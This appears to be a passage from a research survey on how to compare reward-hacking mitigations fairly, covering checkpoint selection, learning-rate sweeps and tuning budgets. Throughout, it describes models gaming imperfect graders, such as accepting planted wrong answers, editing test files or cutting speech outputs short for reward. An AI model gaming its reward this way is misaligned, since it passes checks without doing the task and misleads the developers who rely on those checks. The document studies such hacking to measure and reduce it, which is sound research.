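They also tuned and tested several general remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. Early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9%. At the end of training, the robust error was 55.2% with a penalty on large weights, 48.8% with random patches cut out of the images, and 49.1% with blended images. Combining such remedies with early stopping tended to add little.

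The exception was training on extra unlabeled pictures, which reached 40.2% error at its best checkpoint. Its error late in training averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the lowest value partly reflects luck. Picking checkpoints by test error generally creates this problem, but the effect was small for plain PGD training. The checkpoint chosen using 1,000 held-out pictures had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

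A difference between methods can also remain after early stopping. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) studied cases with very little data in which adversarial training increases robust error. With 20 training pictures of birds, stopping both methods early reduced the gap, but the average error was still 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with standard training.

The analogy with reward hacking is imperfect. The classifiers in these studies overfit their training pictures, which is a different problem from overoptimization. Rice and colleagues could also use held-out pictures to measure what they wanted easily and accurately. Developers who train on a flawed reward often have no such measure, so it is harder for them to use early stopping well.

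### Four ways to align two runs

Researchers comparing two training runs must choose which checkpoints to compare. They can match checkpoints by step, KL divergence or proxy reward, or they can take the best checkpoint of each run. In the worked example, only matching by step makes the slower method look better. The other three choices show a tie, provided that the proxy reward depends on $d$ in the same way for both methods, but each of those three can mislead in other cases.

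Comparing methods at the same training step is the simplest choice, and it is reasonable if the question is what a developer gets for a fixed amount of training. But it doesn't separate how fast a method learns from how well it works. Longer runs help separate the two. If the gap between two methods shrinks as both train longer, slower learning probably explains at least part of it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports no significant change in hacking when its runs on easy problems continued from 400 to 800 steps.

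Aligning runs by KL divergence removes differences in speed, and Gao and colleagues found clean trends this way within any one method. However, they argue against using it to compare different optimizers. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. KL divergence includes every change in the model's output, whatever its effect on the reward. Switching from British to American spelling, for example, increases KL divergence without any hacking. Hacking can also increase greatly with only a small KL divergence. If the starting model hacks in 1% of its answers, a model that hacks in half of them can be as close as 1.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

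The KL divergence can also be hard to calculate correctly. Gao and colleagues used the standard formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be much lower. If the model has only two equally likely answers to a prompt, for example, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

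The method works better for similar algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its algorithm with PPO by varying the penalty coefficient and plotting the final reward against the KL divergence. The two algorithms gave very similar results, even though the default settings had been chosen for PPO. However, the plot shows the reward model's score, so it is evidence about how efficiently the algorithms optimize the reward but provides little evidence about hacking.

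A third option is to compare runs at the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared this way, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. With a pass-or-fail grader, this comparison also removes differences in how much each model has learned to satisfy the grader. If two models pass equally often, the one with more correct answers among its passes has the smaller hacked share.

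*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training reward was an aesthetic score, a program's rating of how attractive an image is. The paper trained every method from a score of 5.51 until it was close to 6.0, then compared the methods on twelve other measures of quality and diversity. The paper's own method, SGPO, was first or second on all twelve. Its Fréchet Inception distance, for which lower is better, was 49.4, compared with 95.2 for DDPO, the method SGPO builds on.

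The match was only approximate, with final aesthetic scores ranging from 5.96 to 6.07. TDPO ended highest, and its gain was 23% larger than SGPO's, so extra optimization could explain some of its poor results. It can't explain SGPO's lead over DPOK, which stopped at a slightly lower score than SGPO and was still worse on all twelve measures. A comparison at one reward level may also miss hacking that starts later, so Yan and colleagues compared the methods at several levels. SGPO was largely robust while the score was below 7 and declined slightly late in optimization.

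Matching on proxy reward fails when the mitigation changes the reward itself, as an ensemble of reward models does, because the two runs' rewards aren't comparable unless researchers score both runs with the same proxy. It also fails when hacking is the only way to reach a high reward. Suppose a baseline model passes a grader on 90% of problems, partly by hacking, and a mitigated model honestly solves at most 65%. The only baseline checkpoint that passes 65% may come from before the hacking began. Comparing the models at that point would show no benefit, even if the mitigation prevented all the hacking that the baseline learned later.

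The remaining option is to compare the checkpoints where each method reaches its highest true reward, rather than those with the least hacking, which would often be the untrained model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest gold score. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

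Their theory also implies that the best KL divergence to allow grows with $\log M$. Comparing two reward models at the same KL divergence could therefore stop optimization too early for the better one or too late for the worse one. Comparing each at its own peak avoids this problem. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so it remains open whether the law holds for trained policies.

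Comparing best checkpoints requires a measure of the true reward, which developers may not have when choosing a stopping signal. It favors noisy methods and methods with more checkpoints to choose from, as the unlabeled-picture result in adversarial training illustrates. It also ignores what happens after the peak, so two methods with equal peaks count as equal even if only one collapses soon afterward.

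### Methods that need no stopping rule

Because of this last flaw, a mitigation may still be worth using even if its true reward peaks no higher than the baseline's. A developer who can't see the true reward can't find the peak of the baseline run. If the mitigated model's true reward stays near its peak however long training lasts, the developer doesn't have to find that peak. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) makes the related point that early stopping may end training while the model could still improve.

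*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point that provably avoids a fall in true reward, given a limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true reward. Training has to stop before any true reward function within that limit starts to fall. Most of the others would still be rising at that point, so the developer will often give up some true reward to get this guarantee. A method that made such caution unnecessary would be useful even if it didn't raise the peak true reward.

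The defense is sound for methods with a real plateau, but a slower learner doesn't have one. In the worked example, the baseline's gold score is within 10% of its peak from about step 260 to step 660. For the method that learns half as fast, this period runs from about step 530 to step 1,330. The slower method gives the developer twice as many steps to stop in, but it also needs twice as much training to reach its peak, and then its score falls in the same way. A lower learning rate might give the baseline a similarly long period to stop in.

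To show that a method needs no stopping rule, researchers would have to train well past the point where the baseline's true reward falls and find that the mitigated model's true reward doesn't fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) provides some evidence of this for IS-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization. In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as judge and three seeds, IS-DPO continued to improve or stayed flat late in training, while the other methods converged early. The paper describes the effect of IS-DPO's penalty as akin to early stopping. IS-DPO also had the highest average win rates across penalty strengths, which goes beyond a pure stopping effect. But the runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they don't show what longer training would do.

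The right baseline for such a claim is a run with a tuned KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence and the gold score leveled off together when the penalty was strong enough, so a standard penalty can already produce a plateau. The height of that plateau depends on the coefficient, because the model settles past the gold score's peak if the penalty is too weak and before it if the penalty is too strong. The penalty seems to have been too strong when Ackermann and colleagues trained their smallest model on school mathematics with a rule-based grader, where it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

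Many mitigations have their own strength setting, which can be as hard to choose as a stopping time. A mitigation that removes the need for a stopping rule is a practical advance if one value of its setting works across tasks that differ in their best stopping time or KL coefficient. If developers have to retune the setting for every task using the true reward, they could have used the same measurements to pick a checkpoint from the baseline run.

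## Learning rate: why identical settings can be unfair

The learning rate sets how large each training update is. Researchers often train a mitigation and its baseline at the same rate so that the two runs differ only in the method, but that rate can be too high for one method and too low for the other. Because the learning rate also affects how much a model hacks, a difference in hacking caused by a poorly suited rate can be mistaken for an effect of the mitigation.

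### How step size affects hacking

A higher learning rate moves the model further in a fixed number of steps. When updates are small, halving the rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the model in nearly the same place. A model trained at a lower rate is therefore like the slower learner in the earlier worked example, and may not have started to hack by the time the run ends.

The learning rate also affects whether the model finds an exploit. A model can learn a hack only after it has produced one and been rewarded for it. If a fraction $p$ of its answers are hacks, the chance of at least one hack among $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 100,000 and 10,000 answers, that is about 10%. But $p$ changes as the model learns other things. If training makes the model more inclined to edit files, for example, $p$ might rise to one in 1,000, and then 10,000 answers will almost certainly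 include a hack. A run with a low learning rate may end before $p$ rises that far.

Once the model has found a hack, updates make it more likely, so the model produces it more often and earns the reward again. A higher rate speeds up this loop, and it can also change the outcome. Suppose a grader passes two answers to a problem, a correct one with probability $\pi_c$ and a hack with probability $\pi_h$, and let $V$ be the total probability of passing. If each answer had its own free parameter and the updates were infinitely small, the odds would change at the rate

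$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_h}{\pi_c} = (\pi_h-\pi_c)(1-V)$$

The more likely answer pulls further ahead until $V$ reaches 1, so a hack that starts behind the correct answer cannot overtake it. But Li and colleagues point out that a hack can overtake the correct answer with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Larger steps can therefore take training to a different end point.

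Experiments with language models show that the learning rate affects at least the timing of reward hacking. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the sampled answers are hacks. In its coding runs with 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, changing only the learning rate could shift the onset markedly. If a run never reaches the halfway mark, *SimHack* records its last step as the onset, although the run might have hacked later.

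### One task at five learning rates

Li and colleagues measured the effect of step size exactly in their toy multiplication task. The model could answer only with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate each string's probability instead of estimating it from samples. In the runs described earlier, the grader accepted the same wrong string for all 64 problems. They also varied how many problems shared a wrong string, from one to all 64. The grader always accepted one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem, so its error rate stayed the same.

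The sharing matters because one network answers all the problems. Each update makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely, and some of that change carries over to other problems. If a wrong string passes on only one problem, updates on the other 63 make it less likely, but no update does this to a wrong string that passes on all 64.

The starting model was correct 44.1% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128, because the team had planted the wrong strings in its earlier training. They then trained it for 400 steps with Adam, using five learning rates and ten seeds. The average results at the two extremes were:

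| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer accepted on one problem | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer accepted on all problems | Final pass rate, wrong answer accepted on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 100.0% |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 100.0% |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | 31.9% (diverged) |

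When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training suppressed those answers in all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and amplified them in all ten at the two highest. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, hacking jumped between the neighboring rates of 0.001 and 0.003. The model passed the grader essentially every time at both rates, so the difference in hacking wasn't visible in its final reward.

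At every learning rate at which training converged, the model hacked more when more problems shared the wrong answer. This was true both with plain gradient steps (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The ranking of the two kinds of grader flaw is therefore much more robust than any claim that training suppresses or amplifies a particular hack.

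The learning rate can change the size of the difference between methods even when their ranking stays the same. In another test, the grader accepted both a wrong string shared by all problems and a different wrong string for each problem. The team compared two repairs that each removed 64 grader errors. Removing the shared string gave higher accuracy than removing the separate ones, by 8 percentage points at a rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003. A paper that used only the lower rate would have made the choice of repair seem much less important than a paper that used only the higher one.

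Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the learning rate for a similar reason. A strong penalty pulls the hack fraction back toward its starting value. This helps if training would otherwise amplify the hack, but preserves the hack at learning rates where training would suppress it. When the hacks were wrong answers that each worked on one problem, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 canceled the whole reduction in the hack fraction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

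The task differs from real training in more than model size. The network gives two-token answers, and it learned the hacks from planted examples instead of discovering them. A shared hack in this task is a single string, while in a real coding environment it might be a general way of editing tests. Li and colleagues suggest that editing the test file resembles a wrong answer that passes everywhere, but they haven't tested this on a real language model. The experiment does show that one learning rate isn't enough to tell whether training amplifies a hack, even when everything else is controlled.

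### Why one rate means different steps

The same experiment shows how an identical learning rate can mislead. As a control, Li and colleagues trained a model with separate parameters for each problem, so that no problem could influence another. When the grader accepted one wrong answer on every problem and both models used a learning rate of 0.003, the hack fraction rose by 0.021 in the control and 0.600 in the shared network. But the control had learned much less by then. It passed the grader 87% of the time and was still improving, so the difference does not show that separate parameters prevent hacking.

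At a learning rate of 0.03, the control passed 99.7% of the time and its hack fraction rose by 0.164. At a rate of 0.001, the shared network could pass just as often with an increase of only 0.028. Either model can appear to hack more, depending on the rates. Li and colleagues selected each model's rate separately, and in several experiments the control trained at 30 times the shared network's rate.

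Mitigations can change the effective step in several ways. If a method multiplies the reward by a constant $c$, then under SGD

$$\theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta (cJ) = \theta + (c\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta J$$

so halving the reward is the same as halving the learning rate. Adam cancels a constant factor like this almost entirely. If there is also a KL penalty, however, the objective becomes

$$c\,\tilde r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = c\left(\tilde r - \frac{\beta}{c} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

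Adam cancels the outer $c$, but halving the reward still makes the penalty twice as strong relative to it. Adam also doesn't cancel changes that affect some prompts more than others. For example, GRPO can divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In Li and colleagues' task, this version of GRPO raised the hack fraction by 0.623 at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.028 for their default algorithm. Unlike the default, GRPO also learned from sampled answers, so the normalization may not explain all of the difference.

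*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts gradients to a set of directions taken from clean training, and reports that this delays the use of shortcuts and better preserves performance on mathematical reasoning. Projecting a gradient this way can shorten it but never lengthen it, so some of the delay could come from smaller steps. Running the baseline at several lower learning rates would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of directions.

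Some methods change the learning rate as part of the fix. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a speech model that earned reward by cutting its recordings short. Its developers suspected that too high a learning rate could cause this, so they introduced a schedule that raises the rate at the start and then gradually lowers it. They also changed how sharply the reward distinguished between outputs, and the two changes together greatly reduced the hacking. A baseline for that method needs the same schedule. Otherwise, the schedule's effect will be mistaken for an effect of the rest of the method.

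*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives every method it compares the same training budget and the same learning rate, $7\times10^{-5}$, so that the methods differ only in the module they add. This prevents the researchers from tuning their own method more than the others, but it favors whichever method suits that rate.

### LoRA variants at their own best rates

A shared learning rate can create false progress, and the clearest evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. Many variants initialize these matrices differently or change how they are trained, and their inventors have reported large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

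They then compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA. On mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they tried learning rates across three orders of magnitude and averaged three runs at each. The ten methods' best accuracies were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. When they tested four of the variants on models with up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps were between 0.43 and 1.81 points.

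The best rates differed much more than the best scores. PiSSA, a variant that starts from the main components of the original weights, needed a rate about ten times lower than LoRA's on the smallest model. The following results are for mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
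| $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | **20.7%** |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | **20.5%** | 19.1% |
| $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

At the lowest of these rates, PiSSA solves 50% more problems than LoRA. At the highest, LoRA leads by more than 4 points. When each method uses its best rate (in bold), their scores differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either method as the winner under "identical settings," depending on the rate.

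Lee and colleagues explain the different rates by the curvature of the loss. For a simple loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ turns $\theta$ into $(1-\alpha\lambda)\theta$. The best rate is $1/\lambda$, and training diverges above $2/\lambda$, so a more sharply curved loss needs a smaller rate. At the start of training, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times LoRA's, which matches its tenfold lower rate. The match is looser for two other variants, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but best rates only about 18 times lower.

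He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. The methods were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of its variants. Some variants may still be better. Lee and colleagues mention that LoRA-One's inventors did sweep the learning rate and reported a gain of about 2%. None of these studies measured reward hacking.

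The same pattern appears in pretraining, the initial training of language models on large amounts of text. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimizers, including some reported to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup was only 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

### Sensitivity in reinforcement learning

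Reinforcement learning of language models is also sensitive to the learning rate. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) started from the recommended settings of VeRL, an open-source training library, and varied one setting at a time. The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the settings tested, the learning rate affected accuracy most. Accuracy improved as the rate rose to $10^{-6}$, then declined.

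The KL coefficient had little influence, but it might have mattered more over a wider range, since the search covered only a tenfold range of coefficients and a 200-fold range of learning rates. The best rate also depended on the schedule. Rates of $2\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ worked better when they changed over the run than when they stayed constant.

Default settings can make a very weak baseline. Chen and colleagues searched over six settings, including the learning rate, while keeping the algorithm fixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the search raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 23.0% to 48.6%. The gain for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 1.6 points. A new method that doubled the Llama model's score over the default recipe might therefore do no better than tuning that recipe.

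No single learning rate suits every purpose, even within one method. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained more steadily on GSM8K at $10^{-6}$ but reached higher accuracy at a larger rate. If the larger rate also led to more hacking, choosing the rate for accuracy instead of stability would produce a baseline that hacks more.

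### A sweep that answers the objection

*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful check. Its method trains a model on freshly generated problems near the limit of its ability, while most of the baselines use a fixed set of difficulty levels. On a task about the exact probabilities of dice rolls, frontier learning reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best baseline, SEC. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so the baselines might have done worse only because they needed a different one.

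To test this, the team trained SEC and a simpler baseline at six learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ and kept everything else fixed. The original rate was best or tied for best for both. Larger rates did worse, and the largest led to near-zero accuracy. Neither baseline exceeded about 35% at any rate.

The check deliberately favors the baselines it includes, which got six learning rates while frontier learning kept one. However, the team left the other baselines out of the sweep and used only one seed. For a gap this large, one seed is probably enough, because across four seeds in the main experiment the standard deviation was 1.2 points for SEC and 1.5 for the simpler baseline. One seed would be much less convincing on the team's number puzzle, where frontier learning led 50.9% to 44.7% and one baseline had a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

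### Running and reading a sweep

The most important rule is to sweep the learning rate separately for every method, including the baseline. The number of trials depends on the tuning budget, but even a short sweep is better than reusing a rate from another method. Each run should finish its own schedule. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training as the learning rate decays, so comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can be misleading.

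When the best result comes at the highest or lowest rate in the grid, researchers should extend the grid until performance gets worse on both sides. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), for example, Adam worked best for one model at a rate of 1 on the paper's scale. With SGD, the loss fell from 6.37 at that rate to 5.12 at 100, the highest rate in the grid, and a further set of runs extends the range to 7,000. The same issue affects mitigations. For gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues chose the highest of the three rates they tried. Lee and colleagues found that many papers with tuned settings reported only the final choice, so readers couldn't tell whether the search had reached the optimum.

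This rule should apply to whatever measure of task performance the researchers use to choose settings, not to the hack rate alone. A learning rate close to zero prevents almost all hacking by preventing almost all learning, so applying the rule only to the hack rate would mean extending the grid downward forever.

Plotting the results against the learning rate, with separate curves for hacking and for correct answers, shows much more than a table of best scores. Suppose that a mitigation only makes the effective step $c$ times smaller. Its hacking at rate $\alpha$ then equals the baseline's at a lower rate:

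$$H_M(\alpha) = H_B(\alpha/c)$$

On a logarithmic axis, one curve is a shifted copy of the other. A real mitigation should change the curve in a way that no shift can reproduce, for example by reducing hacking at the same level of correct answers.

The LoRA results illustrate both cases. In the 1-billion-parameter test, PiSSA's curve up to its peak is close to LoRA's curve shifted to learning rates about three times lower. Beyond the peak, however, PiSSA still scores 15.5% at $1.1\times10^{-3}$, while LoRA scores only 1.5% at about three times that rate. PiSSA therefore tolerates rates above its optimum better than LoRA does, even though its best score is no higher. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of robustness separately from the best score under a comparable search.

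The spacing of the grid also matters. Lee and colleagues used four rates per factor of ten, while Li and colleagues used about two and found that more than half of the rise in hacking occurred between two neighboring rates. Where the outcome changes this abruptly, testing a few extra rates would show whether the mitigation removes the jump or only moves it to a different rate.

If a full sweep takes too much compute, *Survey of Optimizers* suggests scaling the rates so that the early updates of both methods have the same typical size. Researchers can also sweep on a smaller model, but Chen and colleagues found that the learning rate transfers less reliably than settings that have little effect. Rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ could look good on their small model but cause the larger one to overfit. Rerunning the baseline at full size with at least one lower and one higher rate would catch the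 worst of these errors.

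## Equal tuning budgets and how to report them

Even when every method gets a learning rate sweep, we still have to decide how many trials each one should get. A longer search can make one of two equally good methods look better, as the earlier equation for the reported gain implies, and the size of this effect depends on how many trials each method gets. Most work on this problem comes from comparisons of optimizers such as Adam, which don't involve reward hacking, but the statistics are the same.

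### The best of many trials

Suppose that a mitigation and its baseline are equally good. For either one, a random combination of settings gives a score from the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $n$ independent trials is then

$$\mu + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The integrand covers the case in which one of the $n$ trials scores $z$ and the other $n-1$ score less. The value of $e_n$ is 0 for one trial, 0.85 for three, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

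If researchers try 20 combinations for the mitigation and three for the baseline, they should expect the mitigation to win by $1.87 - 0.85$, or about one standard deviation, from the extra search alone. With a mean accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points for both methods, they would report 67.5% against 63.4%.

The size of the gap depends on the normal distribution, but the mitigation's chance of winning does not. If all 23 trials come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the mitigation, with 20 of them, wins with probability 20/23, or 87%. Similarly, if researchers keep each method's run with the least hacking, the method with more trials will usually seem to hack less.

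Extra trials bring diminishing returns. Going from three trials to 20 adds 1.02 standard deviations, but going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64. An extra 17 trials therefore gives a method a large advantage over a baseline that has had three, but almost none over one that has had 100.

Some of the variation between tuning trials comes from random seeds, so the best trial's score is partly luck. Retraining with that trial's settings and new seeds removes this luck from the score, but the method with more trials will still tend to have better settings.

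### The tuning curve

Researchers can estimate how much searching helps from trials they have already run. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this, which later papers usually cite under the name of their co-author Jesse Dodge. It assumes random search, in which researchers draw each trial's settings independently from a fixed range. The best of $k$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $k$ are at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^k$. The expected best score is therefore

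$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_k] = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V \le v)^k - \hat P(V < v)^k\big]$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of the completed trials that meet the condition. The bracket is the probability that the best of $k$ trials is exactly $v$.

Take four trials with scores of 50, 60, 62 and 70. The shares at or below each score are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1. For $k = 2$, their squares are 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 16/16, so the brackets are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The expected best of two trials is

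$$\frac{1\cdot 50 + 3\cdot 60 + 5\cdot 62 + 7\cdot 70}{16} = 64.4$$

compared with 60.5 for a single trial. Plotting this value against $k$ gives the tuning curve, the score a researcher can expect from each tuning budget.

The tuning curves of two methods can cross, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. Card and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network was better beyond that. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words, with training time as the budget. The simplest was best under two hours, a more advanced one was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning the advanced one was best with ten days.

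A study of reward hacking also needs a curve for the hack rate. Suppose the four scores above are the percentages of answers that pass a grader, and the four models hack in 5%, 5%, 10% and 40% of their answers. If researchers keep the model with the highest pass rate, the same weights give its expected hack rate, which is 15% after one trial, 22% after two and 30% after four. In this example, more tuning raises both the expected pass rate and the expected hack rate.

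### Corrections and confidence bands

The formula treats the completed trials as a pool from which each of the $k$ draws can pick any trial, including one already drawn. This makes its estimates too low on average. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, describe a correction that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2020, which averages over sets of different trials. For the example above, the two estimates are:

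| Number of trials $k$ | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| 3 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 70.0 |

The correction removes the bias, but at $k = 4$ its estimate is the best score observed, which may have been lucky. Dodge and colleagues found in a 2021 follow-up that neither formula is always more accurate.

Running too few trials is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM, using 25 random trials of each. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 20 trials by the original formula and after 13 by the corrected one. In another sample of 25 trials, it never did, and a reader could not have detected the contradiction from either pair of curves alone.

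One solution is to draw a confidence band around the tuning curve. The method starts with lower and upper limits, $\ell(v)$ and $u(v)$, for the probability that one trial scores at most $v$. The probability that the best of $k$ trials scores at most $v$ then lies between $\ell(v)^k$ and $u(v)^k$, which gives a band for the whole curve at once. If the trials are independent and the scores continuous, a 95% band contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. The usual alternative, bootstrapping (resampling the completed trials many times), failed badly in simulations as $k$ increased.

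The exact guarantee applies to the median best score, which Lourie and colleagues recommend over the mean. Half of all searches with a given budget do better than the median.

Confidence bands for a tuning curve require many trials. The median best result from 20 trials is at the 96.6th percentile of single-trial results, and a sample of 25 trials contains on average less than one result above that level. Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the curve up to $k$ trials at 80% confidence takes about $6.25k$ trials, so comparing two methods at a budget of 20 would take about 125 trials of each. Few teams have the compute for that many reinforcement learning runs on a large model. Other teams could run the search on a smaller model or report a curve that stops at a smaller budget.

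The band also assumes random search. It doesn't apply when researchers tune settings by hand or use an automatic tuner that learns from earlier trials, because the trials are not independent.

### Protocols with a fixed budget

Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) tried to make comparisons fairer in *DEEPOBS* by supplying tuned baselines. Their software package contains more than twenty test problems and stored results for three standard optimizers, none of which was best on every problem. Everyone who uses the package can therefore compare against the same scores on the same problems. Schneider and colleagues also ask researchers who change the tuning procedure to give every method the same computational budget, but the package doesn't enforce this. For the stored baselines, they tuned only the learning rate.

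Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, gave each optimizer the same number of trials with randomly chosen hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a quantity that researchers set before training, such as the learning rate or the KL coefficient. The paper defines an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, so a method with a badly chosen search range counts as a worse method. To get these distributions, the researchers searched widely on a set of tasks, kept the combinations that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to them. This budget did not equalize the number of hyperparameters or the training time per trial.

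At every budget across nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the option most likely to give the best result. Versions of plain gradient descent were about 20% worse on average with few trials and about 10% worse with many. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters came within 2% to 3% of tuning the learning rate alone, but only at large budgets.

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared 15 optimizers on eight problems at four budgets: one run with default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 tuning runs. They retrained each winning combination with ten seeds, for a total of 53,760 runs. Each optimizer got the same number of trials, but the search ranges followed its inventors' published advice, which was better for some optimizers than for others.

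Without a learning-rate schedule, 50 tuning runs improved on the defaults by a median of about 3.4%. No optimizer was clearly best across the problems. Schmidt and colleagues also found that trying several optimizers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one. Choosing among methods is therefore a form of tuning. If a team tries eight versions of a mitigation and publishes the best, its baseline should get a comparable number of trials, even if the team never changed the learning rate.

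### AlgoPerf's two sets of rules

AlgoPerf is a competition between training algorithms, organized by a working group of the engineering consortium MLCommons. Each entry trains a fixed set of models on fixed hardware, and its score depends on how quickly each model reaches a target performance. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) define two sets of tuning rules in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*.

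Under external tuning, a team submits a search range that must be the same for every task. The organizers draw 20 random combinations from it and count the fastest successful one. They repeat this search five times and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets one run per task, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts toward its result. This is also repeated five times. The original rules gave self-tuning entries three times as long to finish. Both sets of rules equalize the tasks, hardware and tuning allowance, but not the effort each team puts into developing its entry.

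*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which reduced the external search to five trials. The winner, an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the baseline. Under self-tuning, the only entry to beat the baseline was a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no plan for lowering the learning rate. It was about 8% faster. On the seven tasks that it and the external baseline both completed, it was about 10% faster than the external baseline, even though that baseline had five trials.

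*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, with 1.5 times the external-tuning time limit. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first but reached the target on only six of the nine tasks.

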